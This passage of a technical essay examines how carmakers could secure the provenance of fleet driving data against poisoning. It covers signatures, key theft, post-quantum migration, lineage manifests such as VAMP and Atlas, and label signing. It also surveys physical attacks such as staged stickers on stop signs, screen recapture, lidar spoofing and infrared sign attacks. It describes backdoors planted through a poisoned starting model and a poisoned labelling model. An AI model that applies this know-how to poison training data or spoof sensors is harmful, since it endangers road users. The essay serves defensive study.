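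The thief will respond by dating forged clips to February, so the carmaker can't rely on the date in a clip and needs evidence that the thief doesn't control. If the car sent in its hash-tree roots as it drove, a forged February clip won't match them. Otherwise, the carmaker can use the date when a clip reached its server, or a timestamp from an outside service that the car's signature also covers.

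Finding out when the key was stolen is often harder, because extracting it on a workbench sends no message to the server. The car's log may show a gap while its computer was out of the vehicle, and to be safe, the carmaker could revoke everything after the first unexplained gap. If the owner took over the car from the start, there are no genuine recordings to keep.

Certificates that expire quickly reduce the damage from a key theft that nobody notices. If each car must pass attestation every week to renew its certificate, a stolen key is useful for only a few days. Short expiry would also have dealt with the Nikon cameras that kept signing because they never connected to the cloud, as long as the verification sites enforced the expiry date. But an attacker who has also extracted the key behind the attestation can keep renewing the certificate. The carmaker would also need a rule for recordings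 signed under an expired certificate because the car had spent a month without a connection.

An expired certificate can also make an authentic file unverifiable. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A training team can avoid this by checking each clip when it arrives and storing the result with a trusted timestamp and the certificates and revocation list used in the check.

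### When the mathematics weakens

A digital signature is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature some other way. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them.

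The companies didn't name any algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gHale (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had already called on operators of national security systems to speed up the same move.

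Outsiders can't tell from this whether the announcement affects the signatures that cameras and cars use. Carmakers still have reason to prepare, since a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and a car sold in 2027 and kept for 15 years will still be recording in 2042. An update can replace the algorithm on the car's main computer if the processor is fast enough and has enough memory, but not an algorithm built into a circuit in the camera or a root key that the manufacturer wrote permanently into a chip.

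Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA P-256. If a car's eight cameras produced a total of 240 frames per second and each frame were signed with ML-DSA, the signatures would add about 17 megabytes to a 30-second recording. Signing one hash tree root per second would add only about 73 kilobytes, so hash trees become even more useful with post-quantum signatures.

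Newer signature algorithms can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use, but a carmaker that had built HAWK into its camera chips would have had to replace the cameras or stop relying on their signatures.

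Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. For a car, this means spare memory for larger keys, a programmable signing circuit and a secure way to install a new root key. Manufacturers can also sign with two different algorithms, as Apple does for its finished photographs. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms.

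Old recordings also need protection. If somebody breaks a car's signature algorithm in 2035, they could make a video, date it to 2027 and give it a signature that appears to come from the car's old key. Nobody could then distinguish the genuine 2027 clips from forgeries by checking signatures alone.

A carmaker can prevent this by timestamping its archive again while the old algorithm is still secure:

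1. It hashes each clip together with its signature, certificates and existing timestamps.
2. It combines the hashes into a tree.
3. An outside timestamp service signs the root and the current date with a newer algorithm.

If the carmaker does this in 2028, it can still show in 2035 that a genuine clip and its signature existed seven years earlier, when nobody could have forged them. The forger's clip isn't in the tree. A 19-level tree would cover all 400,000 of Rivian's sequences from a single day, with a 608-byte proof for each clip.

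The carmaker has to repeat the process before the newer algorithm weakens too. If only the signature algorithm is at risk, the carmaker can sign the existing roots again, which takes very little computing. If the hash function is at risk, signing the old roots again is not enough, because an attacker might be able to make a different clip with the same hash. The carmaker then has to read every clip and hash it again with a new function, which it can do only for clips it has kept.

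## How is the record of origin kept through blurring, labelling and training?

Before a clip reaches the model, software in the data centre usually blurs faces and number plates, crops the picture, changes its resolution and compresses it again. Each edit changes the bits, so the car's signature no longer matches. The training team can still verify the original but shouldn't train on it, so it needs a way to link the edited clip to the original. There are four main ways to do this, and the resources they require differ enormously.

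### Keeping the original and linking to it

The simplest way to keep the record of origin is to store the original's hash in the edited file's record. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes this for photographs. Each record contains the picture's own hash, the hash of its parent image and a modification level, which is 0 for raw sensor data, 1 for validated content and 2 for modified content. C2PA manifests similarly list source files as "ingredients".

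A link adds only 32 bytes, but the claim it records could be made up. An attacker could add a sticker to a stop sign in the footage, then link the edited file to the genuine clip and claim that only the faces were blurred. Catching this requires running the same blurring program on the original and comparing the result with the edited file. Ryan's design includes random audits that compare the declared edits with the pixels.

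Storage isn't much of an obstacle to keeping the originals. If Rivian's 400,000 daily sequences took 5 megabytes each, the originals would add 2 terabytes a day. Privacy is the harder problem, because the originals still show the faces that the carmaker wanted to remove. If the carmaker has to delete an original, a second system should first repeat the blurring, compare its output with the blurred copy and sign the result, because nobody can check the edit after the deletion.

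### Editing in attested software

The team can instead have a server run an approved blurring program inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of the input, the output and the program. This adds little work to the edit, and Apple already develops its signed photographs in a similar way. But the team has to trust that the approved program only blurs faces.

In Husain and Nguyen's test of two photo servers, described earlier, one of the approved servers secretly kept data about each picture. The data looked like a by-product of machine learning. The server shrank each photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and used it for one training step on a small neural network. Each neuron in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. Training calculates a gradient for each weight and bias, which the software uses to adjust that value.

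For a single photograph, the gradient of each of a neuron's weights equals the gradient of its bias times the matching pixel value. If the bias has a gradient of 3 and two weights have gradients of 0.6 and 1.5, dividing by 3 gives the two pixel values, 0.2 and 0.5. The picture can therefore be recovered from one neuron's gradients. These took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph, and all 27 reconstructions matched the shrunken pictures to within rounding error.

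The server that kept the data took at most 2.1 milliseconds longer to respond in any run. The checks themselves worked, since the client rejected this server once the researchers removed its program from the approved list. The experiment ran on a simulated system with a signing key held in software. The exact reconstruction works only for one photograph at a time and only with this type of first layer.

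A blurring program on the approved list could likewise store the faces it removes. It could also contain a hidden rule that adds yellow stickers to stop signs, and its output would still carry a valid attestation. Husain and Nguyen recommend denying such programs permanent storage and outgoing connections, and having independent reviewers examine their code. Those restrictions would limit leaks but wouldn't prevent false edits. To catch false edits, a carmaker needs the code review or a second program, written by somebody else, that repeats a sample of the edits.

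### Proving the edit mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement would be "I have a picture with a valid signature from this camera, and cropping it in this way gives the picture you see." The verifier never sees the original and doesn't have to trust the editing software.

*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) treats a picture as a long list of numbers. Cropping the picture multiplies the list by a table of zeros and ones, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest. Converting it to greyscale works similarly, except that the results have to be rounded. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh), the system that HyperVerITAS builds on, reveals the rounding errors, which could let a verifier reconstruct much of the original picture. HyperVerITAS hides the errors and proves only that they are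 small.

Greiner and colleagues compared several systems on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. For an 8-megapixel picture cropped to half its size, they measured:

| System | Time to prove | Memory | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 58 s | 22.4 GB | 194 MB | 16 s |
| HyperVerITAS, compact version | 5.5 min | 29.3 GB | 56 KB | 50 s |
| TilesProof | 7.7 min | 3.1 GB | 33 KB | 75 s |
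| VIMz | 29 min | 4.8 GB | 11 KB | 0.3 s |

VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. At 33 megapixels, the fastest version of HyperVerITAS took just under seven minutes and produced a 363-megabyte proof.

These are good results for a photograph that a newspaper edits once. At 58 seconds per frame, a 30-second clip of 900 frames from one 8-megapixel camera would take the laptop about 14.5 hours and produce 174 gigabytes of proofs. Processing 400,000 such clips a day would take around 240,000 laptops. Systems designed for video should do better than this frame-by-frame estimate. Frolov, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *zk-Cinema*, that expresses common video edits as matrix multiplications and stores the video in a format that is easier to prove things about. They describe its speed and scale as competitive with earlier work.

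HyperVerITAS also needs the camera to sign a simpler kind of hash than SHA-256, made by multiplying the pixels by a fixed matrix, because proving knowledge of a 90-megabyte picture with a given SHA-256 hash is too slow. A camera that signs SHA-256 hashes would need new firmware or a new chip.

So far, Greiner and colleagues have implemented only cropping and greyscale. They say the same mathematics works for painting over part of a picture, which could be used to hide faces. Such a proof would show that the editor had changed only the painted area, but not that the area contained a face, so an attacker could paint over a stop sign and still produce a valid proof.

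Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for a clip's metadata. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a proof that a camera took a picture within a given distance of a public landmark, without revealing the exact position. A carmaker could use a similar proof to show a regulator that a clip came from a certain city while hiding the owner's street.

### Signatures that survive cropping

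Another approach is to sign a picture in pieces, so that an editor can remove some of them. In *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025), the camera divides a picture into blocks and makes a new key pair for each picture. It signs each block together with its row and column, then signs the new public key with its permanent key. An attacker can't move a block within the picture, because its position would no longer match the signed one, or bring one in from another picture, because the key would be different.

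To crop the picture, the editor discards the outer blocks and adds the signatures of the remaining blocks. The sum is a single signature of constant size, and the editor needs no secret key to produce it. Any change to the remaining pixels invalidates the signature.

This includes changes from recompressing the picture, which rules the scheme out for most training pipelines. Perazzo and colleagues say that finding an efficient signature that survives both cropping and compression is an open problem. The crop also has to follow the edges of the blocks, and smaller blocks require more signatures. A 3,840 × 2,160 frame contains 129,600 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, or 3,600 blocks of 48 × 48 pixels. At 30 frames a second, even the larger blocks require 108,000 signatures a second for each camera.

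A hash tree would take much less computation. The camera would hash each image block together with a random value, build a tree from the hashes and sign only the root. To remove a face, the editor would delete its blocks and their random values but keep their hashes, so that the team could still recalculate the root. The random values prevent anyone from guessing a deleted block and checking the guess against its hash. However, the edited image would have holes where the faces were, and a model might learn to associate holes with pedestrians.

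For a carmaker that edits its own clips, the most practical choice today is probably attested software that links each edited clip to its original, plus random checks that repeat the edit. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for the few clips it has to show outsiders.

### VAMP and the graph of manifests

The edited clip still has to be connected to its labels, the datasets that contain it and the model trained on it. VAMP, which Stokes and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with signed manifests. A dataset's manifest contains hashes of the data and the labels. The training software and the finished model also have manifests, and the training team checks those of the data and software before training.

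A single hash is enough for a small dataset. For a large one, VAMP can hash each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model processes at once. The training program can then check each minibatch when reading it, which would reveal a file swapped after training began. However, each minibatch size needs its own set of hashes, and engineers often try several.

Manifests can also point to other manifests. A model's manifest might point to those of the datasets it was trained on and the older model it started from, and those manifests point further back. Together they form a graph without loops. An investigator can start at a model and follow the pointers to every dataset, program and earlier model behind it. VAMP can also record manifests in a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on a publisher's clock.

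Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities and all the computers, operating systems and tools that VAMP runs on are secure. They consider this reasonable because they designed the system for security. However, if an attacker controlled a data centre's labelling server, they could use it to sign a valid manifest for false labels.

VAMP also relies on the original signer. A valid manifest proves that nobody has changed the dataset since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may have collected poisoned clips or added them deliberately. In a fleet, the first signers are cars in private garages. VAMP can prevent only poisoning attacks that alter something after a trustworthy party has signed it, although the paper's title refers to preventing poisoning attacks without that limit.

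### Atlas and untrusted data centres

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about the data centre. It allows for dishonesty by cloud companies, websites that distribute datasets and models, and even data producers. It still trusts the service that keeps the log and the people who check it.

Each stage of training works like this in Atlas:

1. The software hashes every input and checks its record in the log.
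2. The stage, such as cleaning data or training, runs inside a TEE.
3. A key created in the TEE signs the hashes of the inputs and outputs, along with details of the software, hardware and settings.
4. The signed record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain.
5. The record goes into a public hash tree that allows additions but no changes.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype with Intel's TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, and used it to adapt two existing language models to new tasks. The prototype added less than 8% to training time. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half.

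Atlas has two gaps that matter for fleets. First, driving models train on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting these is still a problem. They protect data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor, and expect newer hardware to cover more of the work. Second, they exclude physical attacks, even though they assume that the cloud company that owns the machines may be dishonest. Such a company could use a memory probe like Chuang and colleagues' to forge Atlas's evidence. A carmaker that trains in its own guarded building faces less risk of this.

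### What companies sign today

Companies have made the most progress with signing finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The chipmaker NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 for all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the format.

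According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users can check that NVIDIA published a model and that nobody has tampered with it. A model trained on poisoned data before NVIDIA signed it would still pass this check. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, described extending the signing format so that one manifest also covers a model's datasets and other files.

Signatures also do nothing unless somebody refuses files that lack them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks every dataset, model and software package before it enters a training system. The gate allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. They designed the gate for language models and have not yet tested it. They don't expect every file to have a trustworthy signature, and they acknowledge that such checks can't rule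 out a backdoor.

### One clip from the car to the release

To see how these pieces could fit together in a fleet, suppose camera 4711 records a car stopping at a junction, and the clip is used to train version 13 of the driving model.

1. The car signs the clip's hash together with the time window, the position, the driver's actions and a reference to its log.
2. The receiving server checks the signature, the revocation list and the log, then signs a receipt with the results.
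3. The blurring server signs a record with the original hash, the new hash, the version of the program and the areas it blurred.
4. The automatic labeller's server signs its labels together with the hash of the blurred clip and the version of the labelling model.
5. A person corrects one label. The labelling tool signs the old value, the new value and the person's identity.
6. The dataset server signs a list of all the clips and labels it selected, and the rule it used to select them.
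7. The training system signs a record with the hashes of the dataset, the code, the starting model and the finished model.
8. The release team signs version 13 after testing it, and each car checks this signature before installing the update.

Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so an investigator can trace version 13 back to camera 4711. Each step also needs its own key, because an attacker who broke into a server holding all the keys could rewrite the entire history.

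Besides the files, the dataset list in step 6 has to record the labels, how the dataset is divided and the order in which the model sees the data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with any of these three. For example, an insider could move every clip of a stop sign with stickers on it out of the test set, so that testing doesn't reveal that the model ignores such signs.

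### Labels need their own source

A genuine, correctly signed picture of a stop sign still poisons the training data if it is labelled "billboard". The car's signature doesn't cover the label, because the label didn't exist when the car signed the picture. Whoever makes the label therefore has to sign it together with the picture's hash. If the signature covered only the label, an attacker could take a signed "billboard" label from a picture of a real billboard and attach it to the picture of the stop sign.

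For human labels, the signature shows which account made the label. A careless or bribed worker can still sign a false label, and if workers share a password, the record can't show which of them made it. Having a second person label a random sample of clips is a cheap way to catch false labels. If an attacker falsifies the labels of 200 clips and the second person checks 5% of all clips, the chance that the sample includes none of the 200 is about 1 in 28,000. The second person must not be working with the attacker, and must label the clips without seeing the original labels.

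Automatic labels come from a model, so the record has to include the model's exact version. If an attacker has poisoned the labelling model, it may label every stickered stop sign as a billboard, and its server will put a valid signature on each wrong label. The labelling model therefore needs its own record of origin. That record can be long, because the model was probably trained on earlier fleet data labelled by an even older model. Atlas allows for such repeated cycles by including the root hash of one cycle's tree in the next.

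When a network learns to imitate drivers, their actions are also labels. The car should sign these actions together with the video and record whether a person or the driving software was in control at each moment. Without that record, the next model may learn the current model's mistakes as if they were good human driving. Corrections, in which the driver takes over from the software, are particularly valuable for training, so the car should log each one separately with its exact time. The team still can't tell from the signature whether the driver ran a stop sign by accident, on purpose or because a police officer waved the car through.

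### Proving what a model learned from

It's easy to prove that a clip is on a dataset's signed list. In a hash tree for 10 million clips, the proof takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. It is much harder to prove that the training system used exactly this list to make a particular model.

The weakest evidence is a signed statement from the company. Tan and colleagues list what it should contain, including hashes of the datasets, the rule for sampling them, the code, the settings and the random seeds (the starting values for random choices). Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) adds compact fingerprints that let outsiders compare datasets without seeing the data. These records make a false statement easier to expose later, but the company could still have trained on other data.

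With all these details, an auditor could in principle repeat the training and compare the models. For a large driving model, this would cost about as much as the original training, and the two models still may not match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

Attested training, as in Atlas, gives stronger evidence with reasonable overhead. It can show that an approved program read a dataset with a certain hash and produced a model with a certain hash. This evidence depends on the TEE and on the protection for graphics processors, which is unfinished. It also depends on the approved program, which could read additional data if it has a network connection or contains a hidden dataset.

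The starting model is another weak point. An insider could secretly train a model on poisoned clips to plant a backdoor, then use that model as the starting point for an attested run on clean data. The record of the second run would be accurate, but the final model might still contain the backdoor. C2PA recommends that each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) have its own manifest listing the previous checkpoint and the training data. The chain of manifests has to go back to a model with random weights or to an outside model that the carmaker has decided to trust.

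A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would remove the need to trust the hardware or the company. However, the fastest system in Greiner and colleagues' comparison needs about a minute to prove the cropping of one 8-megapixel frame. Training involves far more arithmetic per frame than cropping and usually processes each frame several times, so proving the training of a large driving model this way seems to require far too much computation for now.

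## Can provenance show that a recorded scene was not staged?

Lineage records can trace a driving model back to a clip from a specific camera, and signatures can show that nobody edited the clip after it was recorded. Neither can show whether somebody staged the scene before the car arrived. Better signatures won't change this, because staging alters the light that reaches the camera, before there is any data to sign.

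### Two signs, one recording

If an attacker alters a stop sign to look exactly like one with a patch of paint that has weathered to yellow, both signs send the same light to a passing camera. The camera therefore produces the same pixels, apart from random noise that behaves the same way in both cases. It calculates the signature from the pixels, its key and a few facts such as the time, none of which depend on how the patch got there.

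Now take any test that sees only the recording and its signature and answers "staged" or "innocent". It could be a program, a neural network or a person. Its input is the same for both signs, so it must answer "staged" equally often for both:

P("staged" | attacker's sign) = P("staged" | worn sign)

If the test flags 90% of the attacker's signs, it also flags 90% of the worn ones. If 1 in 20 clips of such signs came from an attacker, that proportion will be the same among the clips the test flags and the clips it passes, so the training team can't use the result to judge which clips are more likely to be the attacker's.

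Staging is often imperfect. The attacker's paint may be slightly too bright, and a good camera may detect that. But if the distributions of staged and unstaged recordings overlap by 95%, no test can have a detection rate more than 5 percentage points above its false alarm rate. Better sensors reduce the overlap only when there is a physical difference to measure. An attacker who uses an ordinary sticker, of the kind that real signs collect anyway, leaves no such difference.

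The argument applies only to tests that use nothing but the record. It doesn't rule out checking a map or sending somebody to look at the junction, because those bring in new information.

### Where the cryptography stops

To get from a valid signature to a clip that is safe to learn from, the training team has to accept five statements:

1. This key signed the recording.
2. Camera 4711 held the key.
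3. The pixels came from that camera's sensor.
4. The street scene caused those pixels.
5. The scene was innocent, meaning that nobody had arranged it to mislead.

Mathematics alone supports only the first statement. The second also requires the key to have stayed secret, and the third requires a camera that signs only its own sensor's pixels, as in Apple's design. Cryptography cannot support the fourth or fifth, because a screen in front of the lens makes the fourth false, and a planted sticker the fifth, while the first three stay true.

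A logic from 1990 makes the missing step explicit. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, wrote down rules for what one party may conclude from another's messages. In their logic, "believes" means only that a party may act as though a statement is true, so the word can apply to a camera. Three of the rules lead from a signature to a fact:

- Message meaning: if the team believes that a public key belongs to the camera, and sees statement X signed with the matching private key, it may believe that the camera once sent X.
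- Nonce verification: if the team also believes that X is fresh, so that it can't be an old message, it may believe that the camera believes X.
- Jurisdiction: if the team also believes that the camera is an authority on X, it may believe X itself.

The last rule requires the premise that the camera is an authority on the statement it signs, and a signature can't supply that premise. A camera is a reasonable authority on its own pixel values, but not on whether anyone has tampered with a sign, because it has no way to check. Without the premise, the logic establishes only what the camera believes. Burrows and colleagues also state that their logic does not attempt to deal with untrustworthy parties, but a camera pointed at a screen isn't even untrustworthy in this sense, since it reports its own pixels accurately.

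*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) argues for signing at the sensor because real pictures and sounds come from the physical world. That is a good reason to prefer sensor signatures to software that tries to spot AI-generated pictures. But staged scenes can also be physical, such as a television showing a fake street or a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it.

### Pictures of pictures

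Recapture makes part of the recording physically false. The picture shows a street stretching into the distance, but the camera was facing a flat screen, and a test can check for that mismatch.

People can't reliably tell a photograph of a screen from a photograph of a real scene. In *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), 43 students each viewed 16 photographs, half of which were of a large television screen. The students were right only 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the researchers had explained the difference beforehand.

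The Scoop system compares two depth maps of the same view. One comes from a time-of-flight sensor, which sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. The other comes from a neural network that estimates depth from the picture alone. When the camera faces a television showing a street, the sensor measures a flat surface, but the network estimates the depth of the street in the picture. Real walls and floors are flat too, but the two maps agree on them, so Scoop can distinguish them from a screen. Scoop splits the sensor's map into separate surfaces and compares each one with the matching part of the network's map, so it can also detect a cardboard figure standing in a real room.

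Liu and colleagues tested Scoop on 122 scenes, using three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard cutouts for the recaptures. With an iPhone 14 Pro, it caught 94.81% of the recaptures, and the reported false alarm rate was 0.02%. With a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, it caught 74.03% and raised false alarms on 17.78% of ordinary scenes. The Samsung's depth sensor uses a different method that works poorly with reflections, and the factory had not aligned it with the main camera.

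The 0.02% false alarm rate is probably a misprint. The other rates correspond exactly to whole numbers out of 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes, but even one false alarm in 45 scenes is 2.2%, or 0.02 as a fraction. If a carmaker checked one picture from each of Rivian's 400,000 daily sequences, it would get 80 false alarms a day at 0.02% and almost 9,000 at 2.2%.

The comparison is also slow, averaging 69 seconds per photograph at the iPhone's full depth resolution. At that rate, checking one picture from each sequence would take about 320 servers running all day. The researchers hadn't optimised the program, and they say comparing whole frames instead of separate surfaces would be much faster, although it would miss partial recaptures.

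This method suits cars with lidar, because lidar has a much longer range than the phones' depth sensors, which reached only about 8 metres. A fleet that relies on cameras has no independent depth map. It could check how objects shift between overlapping cameras, or as the car moves, but an attacker with a screen in front of each lens could in principle display the right shifts, though the video would also have to match the car's recorded speed and steering.

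Two of Scoop's limits matter for road signs. It doesn't work against solid props, such as a life-size 3D-printed model, because their real shape matches the shape in the picture. It also can't distinguish a flat object from a display showing one. A road sign is flat, so if somebody bolts a printed fake to a real pole, the two depth maps will match.

Other detectors search the picture for traces of a screen instead of using depth. A common trace is moiré, the coloured ripples that appear when a camera photographs a screen's grid of pixels. Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, produced fake pictures that largely avoided such traces when an iPhone photographed them on a laptop screen. One detector's accuracy on recaptured fakes fell from 96.3% to 47.2%, and another's fell from 81.0% to 4.5%. Up to about 14% of the new fakes passed both a recapture detector and a detector of AI-generated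 images, compared with less than 1% of ordinary recaptures. Retraining a recapture detector on the new fakes helped it catch those shown on the same screen, but not those shown on a different one.

Most of these pictures showed cats, horses and churches, so the success rate for street scenes is unknown. A 14% success rate might also be too low for an attacker sending clips from a single car, since the 86% that fail would draw attention to the car. Park and colleagues expect depth sensing to expose their fakes, so it is a better basis for a fleet's checks than searching for screen traces.

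### False echoes

Signal injection also makes a sensor record something other than the street. A test can find it more easily in a lidar than in a camera because a lidar emits its own light.

A lidar calculates distance as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time the echo takes to return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. In a simple lidar, any light of the right wavelength that arrives while the sensor is active can register as an echo.

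Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tried such attacks on nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. They could make a chosen shape, such as a car or a person, appear on only one, the old Velodyne VLP-16. Many newer lidars fire at slightly random moments, so an attacker can't time false echoes precisely enough to form a shape. Making real objects disappear is easier, because many laser pulses can drown out the true echoes without precise timing.

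Some of the same researchers later showed that this works on a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that their roadside equipment could aim at a car 110 metres away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack removed objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. If such a car were recording, its log would show an empty road where there was an obstacle.

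Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs with a secret interval between them and ignore echoes with any other interval. The flood attack can still work, because among so many pulses some pairs will have the right interval by chance. A version of the attack adapted to these lidars removed at least 96% of the points in the area under attack.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second secret, the ratio between the strengths of the two pulses. For each shot, the lidar picks a random interval Δt and a random ratio *r*. It accepts a pair of echoes only if the measured values fall within small tolerances τ and ε of the chosen ones:

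|measured interval − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − *r*| ≤ ε

The ratio of the two pulses' strengths stays the same in their echoes because both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object within a fraction of a microsecond. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3 and a thousandth of the light comes back, the echoes have strengths 0.005 and 0.003, and the ratio is still 5 to 3. An attacker now has to match two random numbers at once.

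In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the flood attack made every measurement fail without this protection, while 73% succeeded with it. This result is promising but preliminary, because the researchers worked indoors and tested only one kind of attack. They also scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the ratio check afterwards, instead of running it live on the chip.

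The method works because the lidar chooses its code just before it measures, much as a server sends a fresh random number before accepting an attestation. Longer codes would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues note that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power over a given time, which may harm people's eyes. They also note that using more of the available power for the code shortens the lidar's range.

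An attacker can also catch the lidar's own pulses and send them back late, with the correct code. Nonaka and colleagues say this attack needs a separate defence. But the attack is limited because a delay can only add distance. Sato and colleagues explain that a relayed object can't appear closer than the attacker's device or in a different direction from it.

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps and other cars' headlights. This light carries no code to check, and how it should look isn't known in advance. A carmaker could make its own headlights flicker in a secret pattern and search for that pattern in the video, but daylight would probably make it too faint to detect.

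### Comparing the sensors on one car

Comparing data from different sensors can reveal some problems that one sensor's data would not. If a pedestrian disappears from the lidar data but still appears in the camera footage, the training team can discard the clip. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, then detected the attack by comparing the lidar's estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

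These checks require the car to save the right data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that the false points from a flood attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the finished point cloud. Its method instead uses the full waveform, which records how much light came back at each moment. A company that stores only the points does not keep that evidence.

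Attackers can also use electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to manipulate a lidar's output in *PhantomLiDAR*. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes how similar interference can change the colour of a traffic light in a camera's picture. If the interference reaches only one of two cameras with overlapping views, comparing their pictures may reveal it.

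Shining infrared light on a road sign falls between signal injection and staging, because the camera correctly measures light that is really there, but a pedestrian would see an ordinary sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents an infrared display that makes software misread a traffic sign while people notice nothing unusual. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes outdoor tests of a related attack, with a car approaching the sign at 10 and 30 km/h. A second camera with an infrared-blocking filter should record the ordinary sign, so the difference between the two cameras' images would be physical evidence of the deception.

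### When every sensor is right

Attack (d), in which somebody puts stickers on real stop signs and drives past, leaves no such trace. The front camera records the sticker, the lidar measures a flat plate at the right height, and a side camera records the sign as the car passes. A coded laser pulse returns with the correct code because it bounced off a real sign. Adding more sensors would only produce more agreement, because the scene is staged by virtue of why somebody put the sticker there, which no sensor can measure.

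An insurance fraud in California shows that people can expose a staged recording by means other than provenance. The California Department of Insurance's *Bear-suit attacks on luxury cars for insurance payouts lead to convictions* (2026) describes a claim, supported by a video, that a bear had climbed into a Rolls-Royce at Lake Arrowhead on 28 January 2024 and damaged the interior. The car and the movement inside it were real, but the bear was a person in a costume, and a camera that signs its recordings would have signed the video anyway.

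KSL's *Insurers say bear that damaged luxury cars was actually a person* reports that an insurance company became suspicious when it viewed video of the supposed bear. Detectives then found that two other insurers had received claims for damage to two Mercedes on the same date and at the same location. A state wildlife biologist watched the footage and concluded that it clearly showed a human in a bear suit. Searchers found the costume in the suspects' home. The insurers had lost $141,839. Three people pleaded no contest and received jail sentences, and a fourth was due in court in September 2026.

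Watching the video was enough to raise suspicion because a person in a costume doesn't look quite like a bear. Nobody solved the case by asking which camera recorded it. If the group had lured a real bear into the car with food, the biologist would have found nothing wrong, and the investigators would have had to rely on the matching claims and any other evidence they could find. A stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it presents the same problem as a real bear would have, because the sticker looks exactly like any other.

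### Evidence from outside the car

A carmaker can look for evidence that the attacker doesn't control, starting with data from other vehicles. If one car records a sticker on a sign at 14:09, and unrelated cars record the same sign without it at 14:05 and 14:15, either the first car's data is false or somebody put the sticker up for a few minutes. If the other cars also recorded the sticker, it was really there. That rules out an edited file, a tapped cable or a screen, but it doesn't show who put the sticker up or why.

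Other drivers' behavior may be more useful evidence than their camera footage. If the fleet records 60 passes of the sign in a week, and the cars stop on all but the attacker's three, those three clips stand out. This check requires passes by cars the attacker doesn't control. An attacker can get around it by bringing a second car or choosing a quiet road that no other fleet car uses.

Another camera may also have recorded what happened beforehand. The California Department of Insurance's *‘Road rage doesn’t pay’* (2026) describes a driver in San Jose who filed an insurance claim after a truck rear-ended him. The collision was real, but dashcam footage showed that he had started the road-rage incident that led to it. In a fleet, a clip from an earlier car might show someone on a ladder next to the stop sign.

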